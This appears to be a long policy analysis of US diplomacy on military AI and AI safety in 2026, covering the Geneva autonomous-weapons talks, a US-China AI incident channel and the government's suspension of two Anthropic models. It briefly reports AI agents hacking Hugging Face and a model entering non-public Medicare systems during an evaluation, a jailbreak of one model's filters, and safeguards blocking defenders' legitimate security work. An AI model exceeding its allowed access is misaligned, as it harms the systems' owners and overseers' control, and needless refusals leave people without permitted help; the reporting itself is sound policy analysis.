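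At first, a clear majority backed the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, opponents had offered the alternatives "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol". On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed to know what it meant. During the night, supporters of a treaty accepted an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", then dropped the presumption that it would be a protocol.

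Before dawn on November 21, the conference agreed that the experts would spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating "by consensus, an instrument", and that countries would decide on its legal force at the end. At about 2 a.m., the draft had been a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both of the quoted terms, and they were gone by 3:30.

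The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but conceded that it could be seen as falling short, according to Newsday's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots, which had counted 98 countries as supporting a binding text or open to one, called the mandate watered down.

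Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted, which is fair about Russia but slightly too strong about the United States. The United States had asked for five years of talks and a guarantee that the result would be non-binding, but it got two years and no guarantee. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering in bad faith but said the Americans were looking for a consensus, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

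The distinction limits how much damage export promotion could have done in Geneva. Even if Secretary Rubio had ignored exports and instructed the delegation to support a treaty, Russia alone could still have blocked the mandate. American support might have made Russia's position more uncomfortable, especially if China had joined in, but Russia had already held out against most of the other governments through an all-night session.

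Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one elsewhere, as governments did with landmines in 1997 after the CCW failed to ban them. Just Security had predicted loud calls to use the General Assembly if the conference did not agree on a full negotiating mandate. Such a treaty would probably not include the United States, Russia or Israel, which are among the countries whose autonomous weapons cause the most concern.

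### An older American position

American governments opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons long before they had an AI export programme. In 2018, during Trump's first term, the United States was among a handful of countries, including Russia and Israel, that resisted opening treaty negotiations at the CCW. The Biden administration took much the same view, and at the previous review conference, in December 2021, its delegation rejected a binding instrument and proposed a voluntary code of conduct. The Political Declaration, issued 14 months later, was in effect such a code with a wider scope.

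So the American position on a treaty in November 2026 was the usual one, not a loss of restraint diplomacy. The independence explanation fits it well, because the Pentagon wants to keep its freedom to develop these weapons whichever party is in power and whatever exports the State Department is promoting.

A commercial version of this explanation is that the United States, a major arms producer, may want to export autonomous weapons as well as use them. But that interest is also older than the 2025 order. It belongs to the defence industry, and testing it would require looking at arms sales rather than Commerce's AI packages.

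Both the Biden and Trump administrations opposed a treaty, but they differed on voluntary rules. Biden's officials offered a voluntary text as an alternative, and it gained more than 50 endorsers. Trump's officials let it lapse and voted against a three-day meeting. They have not ruled out voluntary rules on autonomous weapons altogether, since in Geneva they proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines. But they have so far put forward nothing comparable to the Biden text.

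### The order of events

Just Security dates the end of the Declaration's meetings to the change of administration. President Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and signed the AI export order on July 23. By that account, the meetings stopped some months before the order, and before Commerce's programme, Pax Silica or the first meeting of the Secretary's export finance group, so none of these could have displaced the Declaration's work.

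The order of events is a little less certain than it looks. Just Security does not date the last meeting, and new administrations often pause inherited programmes while they review them. Officials may have meant to restart the meetings in the summer of 2025 and found that the department had new priorities, though nobody has reported such a plan. The administration was also promoting AI abroad before July, for example through its deals with Gulf states. One could therefore argue that the export drive began early enough to displace the meetings, but that argument treats the drive and the new administration as almost the same thing. It comes close to conceding that the drive and the halt to the meetings had a common cause.

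The UN vote, the A Coruña summit and the Geneva conference all came after the order, so on timing alone any of them could be a case of displacement. But each has an explanation that does not involve exports: the administration's stated hostility to UN control of AI, the closure of the disarmament office, and a treaty policy at least eight years old.

Dropping the Declaration also had no obvious commercial benefit for the United States. None of the ten measures prevents an American company from selling anything. They might even help sales, since an army that knows how to test AI is a better customer and less likely to have an embarrassing accident with an American product. An administration that cared only about exports could have kept the Declaration and asked the buyers of its AI packages to endorse it. This would have taken little effort and partly filled the gap that Commerce's rules left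 on military use.

Export diplomacy also did not stop some of America's partners from disagreeing with it in Geneva. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belong to the European Union, which signed the Pax Silica declaration in June 2026, and the State Department wants to start its cargo-checking scheme in Panama. Five months after the EU's signature and three months after the Panama announcement, all four countries were proposing the binding treaty that Washington opposed. Britain, Japan and South Korea, which helped to found Pax Silica, resisted binding rules, according to the Guardian, but their own armed forces and arms industries also gave them reason to do so.

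### The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy

On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, released a new AI strategy. Just Security reports that responsible AI appears only in a subtitle of the document. The Pentagon wants "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism" and limits the use of AI only to "any lawful use". Its National Defense Strategy, from the same period, dismisses the rules-based international order as a "cloud-castle" abstraction.

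These documents are useful evidence because the Pentagon does not run the export programme. If diplomats had neglected military AI in order to sell data centres, the armed forces would have had no reason to lose interest in responsible AI at the same time. A common cause would affect both departments, since the same president appoints their leaders. Trump has said that he does not "need international law", so it would be odd if his appointees at the State Department had kept recruiting endorsers for a voluntary declaration about it.

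"Any lawful use" also matches what American diplomats said in Geneva ten months later, that existing law is enough. In practice the phrase is less restrictive than the Declaration. It can be lawful to field a system after little testing, or to give it to soldiers with little training, if they use it within the laws of war. The Declaration includes promises about testing and training because an army can follow the law and still have an accident.

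The strategy is limited evidence. It came out about a year after the Declaration's meetings stopped, so it cannot have caused the halt. The Pentagon's language may also have changed quickly, since two months before the strategy was published the American delegate at the UN was still citing the Pentagon's ethical principles with pride. Fear of falling behind China could have moved the Pentagon in this direction under another president, though it did not stop the Biden administration from promoting the Declaration.

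Export promotion could still displace arms control later, if a future Secretary of State wanted to revive the Declaration. The staff who ran it would have moved on, the Secretary would have an export strategy to manage, and companies selling AI to foreign armies might lobby against new promises about testing. There is no sign yet that AI exports have displaced any US diplomacy on military AI. Such a sign would be an official proposing a revival and being overruled because of exports.

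## Autumn 2026: AI safety at the United Nations and in talks with China

In November 2025 the Trump administration voted against holding three days of UN talks on military AI. Less than a year later it was discussing the dangers of AI with China, and the two presidents had agreed that their governments should warn each other of serious incidents. That is a mild form of restraint diplomacy, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also negotiates with Beijing over tariffs, leads the talks for the United States.

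### From Beijing to New York

The talks began with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. During the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing AI guardrails. The two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Such a protocol would mainly restrain third parties such as criminals. The two governments might have had to make their companies guard models better, but neither would have limited what it built.

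Accounts differ on how much the two sides settled in May. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, wrote that they had agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety but announced few details. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, wrote that they had discussed the idea without formalising it. Nothing public followed for four months.

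Some former American officials wanted the talks for reasons largely unrelated to restraint. Chow reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued in July that talks show Washington where Chinese AI is going and where it is vulnerable. Chinese officials can use the same meetings to study American AI.

On September 20, four days before Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, Associated Press, 2026). China's commerce ministry later called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI, though it was only the first under Trump, because Beijing had also held AI talks with the Biden administration.

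Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal, but it had accepted by the end of the week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. On September 25 the White House said the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and agreed to set up a communication channel for SI incidents. China's State Council published nearly the same sentences the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI". The White House had also announced that the two leaders agreed to call the technology super intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

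### What a notification would involve

Neither government has published rules for the channel, but an example shows what they would need to cover. Suppose a model escapes a test at an American company and breaks into a Chinese ministry's computers. The company would have to notice and tell the US government. An American official would have to decide that the incident was serious enough to report, then reach a Chinese official with the authority to act on the warning. The Chinese side would have to decide whether to believe that it was an accident.

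Similar incidents have already happened elsewhere. In July 2026 a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A month earlier an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

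The Australian incident shows why the reporting threshold is hard to set. If an American model entered a Chinese statistics service but took no personal data, American officials might consider the incident too minor to report. Chinese officials who found an American program inside a government system might well disagree. But a low threshold would require each government to tell a rival about many of its own companies' weaknesses.

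By mid-November the two governments had not said publicly what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria and an agreed response, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The governments also cannot agree on a name for the technology, so they may be defining it differently.

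Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private-sector involvement is missing. A government can report only what it knows, and companies run most of the powerful models. The channel would therefore work much better if each country required its companies to report incidents to the government.

An alert system is attractive mainly because it requires so little trust. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the two sides need only acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. That is useful because the two governments distrust each other so much. On September 8, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by harvesting their output. China called the accusation groundless.

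The channel's weakness is that nobody can check the reports. A government has good reason to send a warning when the other side would notice the incident anyway and might mistake it for an attack, so the channel could be most useful in those cases. Governments have much less reason to report that a laboratory briefly lost control of a model inside its own data centre, although safety researchers everywhere would want to know.

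The two countries also have a poor record with hotlines. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Harjani thought the alert system was an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but doubted that the governments would use it effectively and expected it to do little to slow the competition between them.

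### What Trump told the General Assembly

Trump publicly rejected controls on AI that same week. On September 22, two days after Bessent made the proposal to He, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the White House summit, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is". He claimed that this was China's position too and added that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). Hours later, Xi stood beside Trump and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

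Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, takes this as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match. They do differ, but less than it appears. The American delegate who opposed the UN talks in 2025 had welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN, which would include an alert channel between the US and China. Such a channel also doesn't require either country to slow its AI development, so Trump could agree to tell Xi about accidents without changing American AI policy.

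Trump took a similar position at the summit, where he agreed to the channel but expressed reluctance to add new guardrails because the United States might lose its lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In June Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest AI risk for America, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (2026). A negotiator who believes this can exchange warnings with Beijing but is unlikely to offer a cap on the computing power that American laboratories may use.

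### What Amodei and Altman asked of the Security Council

On September 23, between Trump's speech and the summit, the heads of two leading American AI companies told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules for it.

Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed doing this in stages. Governments would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He also said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which undercuts the industry's usual argument that no company can risk slowing down.

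Washington and Beijing have started with a small version of Amodei's last stage. The earlier stages are closer to what the State Department's arms control officials already do. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to make biological weapons by any means, so a ban on using AI to make them would add little to their obligations. Under Secretary Thomas DiNanno, who oversees these officials, also wants an AI system to help verify compliance with the treaty. Such a ban would be an obvious way for them to enter AI diplomacy, but there is no public sign that the administration has taken up Amodei's proposal.

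Other speakers at the Security Council worried more about who would control the technology. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said the bigger risk was that a few companies and countries would control powerful AI. When OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked this, so the team used an open Chinese model.

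Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led AI organisation, warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this partly as criticism of American controls on advanced chips. If that reading is right, the warning is some evidence that commercial policy can weaken the credibility of American safety proposals. But the policy at issue is export controls, and export promotion would, if anything, address Pakistan's complaint, at least for countries that Washington is willing to sell to.

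### The committee vote of November 25

Two months later the United States opposed another UN resolution on AI. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved the Russian-drafted text by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The resolution would endorse the UN as a place for governments to discuss civilian AI and economic development. It also addresses support for a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

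This vote is weak evidence of continued American opposition to restraint. In the 2025 vote on military AI, only four countries sided with the United States, including Russia and North Korea. This time the opponents included Japan, Norway and Switzerland, and the European Union also objected. Several of these governments had supported rules on AI elsewhere. Ireland, speaking for the EU, complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

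The United States had a different objection, that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. An exporter might well make that argument, since a UN text favouring one kind of AI could hurt companies that sell another. But the draft set no limits on anyone's AI, so even a purely commercial objection would not have prevented any.

The American position on AI was close to the mainstream compared with its positions on other resolutions before the same committee. In a vote on international trade that day, only Argentina and Israel joined the United States in opposing a resolution that 134 countries supported. A resolution on sand and dust storms passed by 179 votes to three, and the American delegation could not support its references to meetings in Tehran.

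### Who runs the channel with China

The same people are in charge of the AI talks and the trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) names He, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, as participants in the New York meeting. The Chinese news agency describes an economic and trade consultation and adds in a sentence at the end that the teams also talked about AI. In May 2025, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* named the same three men as their countries' negotiators on tariffs.

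Bessent has said the United States began the AI dialogue at Trump's direction. Neither Xinhua nor Sedensky names anyone from the State Department at the New York meeting. No role for the department's arms control officials has been made public since, though they may have helped write the American proposal or joined later meetings of experts.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave the department's fullest account of the talks on November 10, after a G7 meeting. Reporters asked whether the United States and China had held serious discussions on AI guardrails since the September summit. Rubio said technical experts had talked but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). He said each side had heard the other's perspective and called the discussions "still a work in progress". He wanted the subject raised at the coming summit.

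In a speech in New York that evening, Bessent said the two sides expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. They were also setting up a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

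The two accounts are compatible, because Rubio was asked what had happened since September, while Bessent mostly described what he hoped would happen next. Even so, the Treasury Secretary could list an agenda, and the Secretary of State either could not or chose not to. China's public summary of the dialogue also omitted Bessent's topics, so they may have been only American hopes.

The State Department would have been a natural choice to run the channel. In 1988 it opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, staffed around the clock, to exchange notifications with Moscow about missile launches and similar events. The center's officials know what such a message should contain and how to make sure someone at the other end reads it. The department's new Bureau of Emerging Threats is responsible for AI security. The governments have not said who will staff the channel, so either office could still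 run it.

There are ordinary reasons for giving the talks to Bessent instead. He and He Lifeng had been negotiating since at least the spring of 2025, and adding a subject to talks that are already going well is easier than starting new ones. Diplomats also did not do especially well in the talks under Biden, to which Beijing sent no engineers. But trade negotiators are no better qualified than diplomats to assess an AI model, so it matters a lot who took part in Rubio's technical-level conversations.

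The administration was evidently still interested in discussing older kinds of dangerous weapons with its rivals, though the discussions were far from a treaty. On November 19 Trump, Xi and Russia's President Vladimir Putin talked for more than an hour, including about nuclear weapons, in the first three-way talks of this kind, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks, discussing nuclear arms* (2026). Rubio had said nine days earlier that officials were working to organise such a meeting.

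### Were chip controls on the same table?

If the AI talks were really about trade, the most likely bargain would involve chips. China wants advanced American chips, and the United States could offer to sell it more in return for Chinese safety commitments. The United States could also drop a safety request in return for something it wanted more.

The American side kept chip export controls out of the AI discussion on September 20, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Loosening those controls was still one of Xi's top requests for the Washington summit that week, Roytburg reports. So the same people sometimes dealt with both subjects, but apparently not in the same negotiation.

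Events in November support this. The United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington would probably not have done this if it had been trading chips for Chinese cooperation on safety. Beijing did not abandon the AI talks in response. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to strengthen communication on AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

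It is unclear how much the presidents agreed on in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance reports an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, while Xinhua describes a call by Xi for better communication. Xinhua's account is safer to rely on until either government publishes a text. The September announcements had promised another exchange in November, but two days before the summit the governments had not announced a separate date for it.

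### Safety talks or trade talks?

There is a good case that the AI dialogue is an extension of trade bargaining. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that the White House listed the September agreement on AI alongside a Board of Trade, a Board of Investment and arrangements on tariffs and rare earths. In his November speech, Bessent cited Chinese promises to buy 25 million metric tons of soybeans and 10 million of coal before he mentioned the AI dialogue.

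The presidents also had limited time to discuss AI. Their Shenzhen meeting lasted about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and Trump wanted to talk about Iran, oil shipments and getting China to "do more for our farmers". George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both governments might prefer to start with something easy. A president who wants quick results to show voters would probably agree. Sales could plausibly crowd out safety in this way, but they would be sales of soybeans and beef, which are unrelated to the AI export programme.

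But the subjects Bessent listed, which were testing models before release, keeping humans in command and reporting accidents, do not help anyone sell anything. They also go further than what the administration asks of its own exporters, since Commerce does not require safety tests for the AI packages it promotes abroad. The United States proposed the alert system itself, and nobody has reported that either side made a trade concession in exchange for it, though trade negotiators usually seek something in return for what they offer.

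A limited kind of restraint diplomacy appears to have survived, and trade officials are doing it. The evidence does not establish that they took it from the arms control officials. The State Department's best-known work on AI restraint, the Political Declaration, concerned military AI and had stopped more than a year before the New York meeting. The alert system was a new task, and there is no evidence that DiNanno's officials asked for it and were refused.

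Export promotion does not explain the choice either. Bessent and Greer do not run the AI export programme, and its purpose is to win customers away from China. The common cause explanation fits better but needs some adjustment. If the administration's leaders simply disliked limits, they would not have proposed an alert system that requires the United States to report its own failures. They seem to reject any arrangement that gives the UN authority over AI or slows American companies down. Almost any agreement that AI safety advocates want would do at least one of these things.

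The arms control bureau may currently be the wrong office for those advocates to lobby. An advocate who wants the alert system to cover near misses in laboratories, or to require companies to report them, would probably do better to persuade the Treasury. This could change if the two governments ever agree to something that needs checking, because Bessent's negotiators know about tariffs and would then need people who have written inspection rules.

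The dialogue is also fragile because it is attached to the trade talks. The trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027, although BigGo Finance reports that the leaders agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. Analysts told CNA that the new chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could strain the relationship (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). If the relationship broke down, Bessent and He might stop meeting, and the governments would lose their AI talks when they most needed a way to explain an accident. A permanently staffed alert office with its own line to Beijing could keep working during a tariff war.

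## June 2026: the government suspends access to two American models

Three months before it proposed the alert channel to China, the Trump administration made the American company Anthropic withdraw its two most powerful AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on security grounds. The government gave up sales to impose this limit, less than three weeks before applications to its own export programme closed. This case runs counter to the displacement claim that the government will give up limits to win sales.

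Anthropic released both models, Fable and Mythos, on June 9. They share an underlying model that is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Fable was for the general public, so Anthropic gave it filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of organisations, for defending computer systems.

### A phone call, a letter and a shutdown

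Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way to get past Fable's filters (a "jailbreak"). *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on June 11. The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at President Trump's direction, according to *How the world's top AI models were revived* (Axios, 2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

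The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, though both accounts leave little time to investigate a technical claim. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had raised no such concern before that Friday and then set a 90-minute deadline. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* describes about 24 hours in which senior officials tried to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily.

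Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Press accounts differ on whether the letter gave a reason. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story, says Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, says he gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws about military intelligence use. Lutnick seems to have named a type of dangerous user without explaining how the jailbreak would help such a user.

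The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations to get an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then told the officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports concern that China could copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers.

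It is also unclear how dangerous the jailbreak was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same software flaws. Fable had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every other model the company tested could do that too. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but outside cybersecurity experts told the administration much the same in an open letter. If they were right, removing Fable did little to keep this ability from attackers.

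### Was using the models an export?

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that, with immediate effect, it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

The letter cited two authorities, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that neither fits well. One is a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, yet Lutnick applied it to every foreign national, including citizens of allied countries. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology, but it covers only exports. A person who uses Fable over the internet receives its answers but not the model itself, because the weights, the numbers that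 make it work, stay on American servers.

Commerce also relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The essay objects that a foreigner who reads Fable's answers has not seen the technology behind them, and that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract much of a model's ability from its answers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's case was at least plausible, because some answers might count as controlled technology. But in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

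On June 18, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same ability, and whether the department had consulted other agencies, as the law requires for emerging technology (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Five days later, an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government.

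### Foreign users, or everyone?

The order covered only foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off all users, including Americans. This is why some accounts describe a ban on foreigners and others a worldwide shutdown. Axios reports that when Amodei realised the order effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick told him that was the goal.

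Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA rejected its first fixes. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations resume using Mythos. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable came back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to help them test the safeguards before release. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with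 American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

### Buyers and allies

The suspension was an embarrassment for the American AI Exports Program. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the administration, told Axios it showed that the thinking behind the programme no longer mattered to the people making decisions (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). An industry source predicted in the same article that foreign customers would hesitate to commit to American AI if Washington could switch it off. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer was less alarmed. He thought the suspension might be a one-off, but that companies would need a backup in case one layer of a package became unavailable.

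Commerce had received 78 applications by June 30, the day the controls ended, which suggests that American companies were not put off. But the industry source was worried about buyers, and applications from sellers don't show how buyers reacted.

Some foreign reactions were angry. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the United States had a real kill switch and was willing to use it, and Asian technology executives promoted their own products as alternatives, according to The Jerusalem Post. But the European Union signed the Pax Silica declaration that month. European governments evidently disliked depending on Washington but still wanted access to its technology.

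At the G7 summit in France, allied leaders reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel that would restore access for vetted governments and companies. Chavez (2026) infers in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* that allies most want access on predictable terms. That would give American diplomats something to bargain with, because only Washington can offer them.

### What the State Department did

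Accounts of the decision mention officials from Commerce, the Treasury and the White House, but nobody from the State Department. The NSA joined the technical talks that followed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio may still have heard privately about the planned restriction, since he was also national security adviser when he signed the 2025 Action Plan. There is no public evidence that the department argued for the restriction, opposed it or learned of it late.

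The procedure let Commerce act without the approval of the State Department, which is responsible for AI export strategy. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the order had no interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licences, but "is informed" letters do not require their formal sign-off (S&P Global, 2026).

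The State Department did have to explain the decision abroad. The talking points against a "kill switch" that Rubio sent to diplomats on July 16 did not mention Anthropic. They said that "pausing narrow uses" of a technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, was not a kill switch. That description does not fit the June suspension, which cut off every foreign user for every purpose. Rubio also told diplomats to present American AI infrastructure as the buyer's own property ("It's yours"). But owning a data centre will not help a government much if the model it uses runs on someone else's servers and Washington blocks access.

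Jacob Helberg, the under secretary who leads Pax Silica, gave a better defence in an interview published the same day (Seth 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*). He said the government wanted to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries, and had therefore set up a process for releasing such models safely.

This is a reasonable defence of the restrictions on Fable, which anyone could use. It is less convincing for Mythos, because many of its users were looking for weaknesses in the infrastructure Helberg wanted to protect. Axios reports that losing Mythos weakened allies' cyber defences. American organisations regained access first, on June 26, and Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners four days later. Doubts about the South Korean company might have justified removing it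 from the list, but they were a poor reason to cut off everyone else on it.

The suspension created extra work for the diplomats who promote exports, because they had to reassure customers about another department's safety decision. None of this took work away from arms control officials.

### Rasser's middle course

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks a trusted way to judge whether a model is dangerous and proportionate remedies when one is. He wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with adequate funding, protection against industry influence, and emergency powers written for the purpose. The United States and its allies would eventually recognise each other's reviews.

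Critics may object that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system is already captured, since one company's unverified claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. He also notes that the Pentagon had been feuding with Anthropic since the winter, which made retaliation easy to suspect. Such suspicions would be easier to confirm or dismiss if an agency had to publish its reasons.

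The government had several milder options in June. Chavez would normally give a partner notice and a chance to fix the problem, then slow the service or arrange a supervised handover before cutting it off. The government could also have asked Anthropic to send every cybersecurity question to an older model until the two sides agreed on a fix. Fable's filters already did this with the requests they blocked.

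However, the jailbreak got past those filters. An official who no longer trusts a filter will not trust a better one, at least until someone has tested it. Limiting a model to vetted users works even if the filters fail. Commerce did this with Mythos on June 26. OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 Sol model to about 20 organisations that the White House had approved, according to the law firm Steptoe. Existing arrangements therefore allowed the middle course that Rasser wants, at least for companies willing to cooperate.

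But those arrangements were as opaque as the shutdown. OpenAI's list was secret, nobody could apply to join it, and the company said such a process should not become the long-term default. Officials had already found milder remedies but were applying them without published rules, which supports Rasser's case for an agency more than his case for new remedies.

An agency would not necessarily be independent of the president, who personally directed the June order. Chavez points out, in discussing surveillance, that a statute will not solve the problem of presidential control over personnel unless it also protects the decision-makers. If a jailbreak really let amateurs attack a power grid, the agency would also have to act before finishing its review, and its first decision might look much like Lutnick's letter. It could do better afterwards by giving the company its evidence and setting a date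 to reconsider the order.

Since June the administration has moved towards regular review of new models. By October it had a framework for the most advanced models but had not published it, and outsiders could not tell whether the framework barred companies from sharing those models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). In Congress, a bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm" (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*), which would give shutdown orders a firmer legal basis.

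Of Rasser's proposals, mutual recognition would most need diplomats. For the United States and Europe to accept each other's test results, they would have to agree on which tests a model must pass. The two have already committed to pursue a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. An agreement on testing AI models could become restraint diplomacy if it required American developers to meet the common standard.

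### Could exports carry limits?

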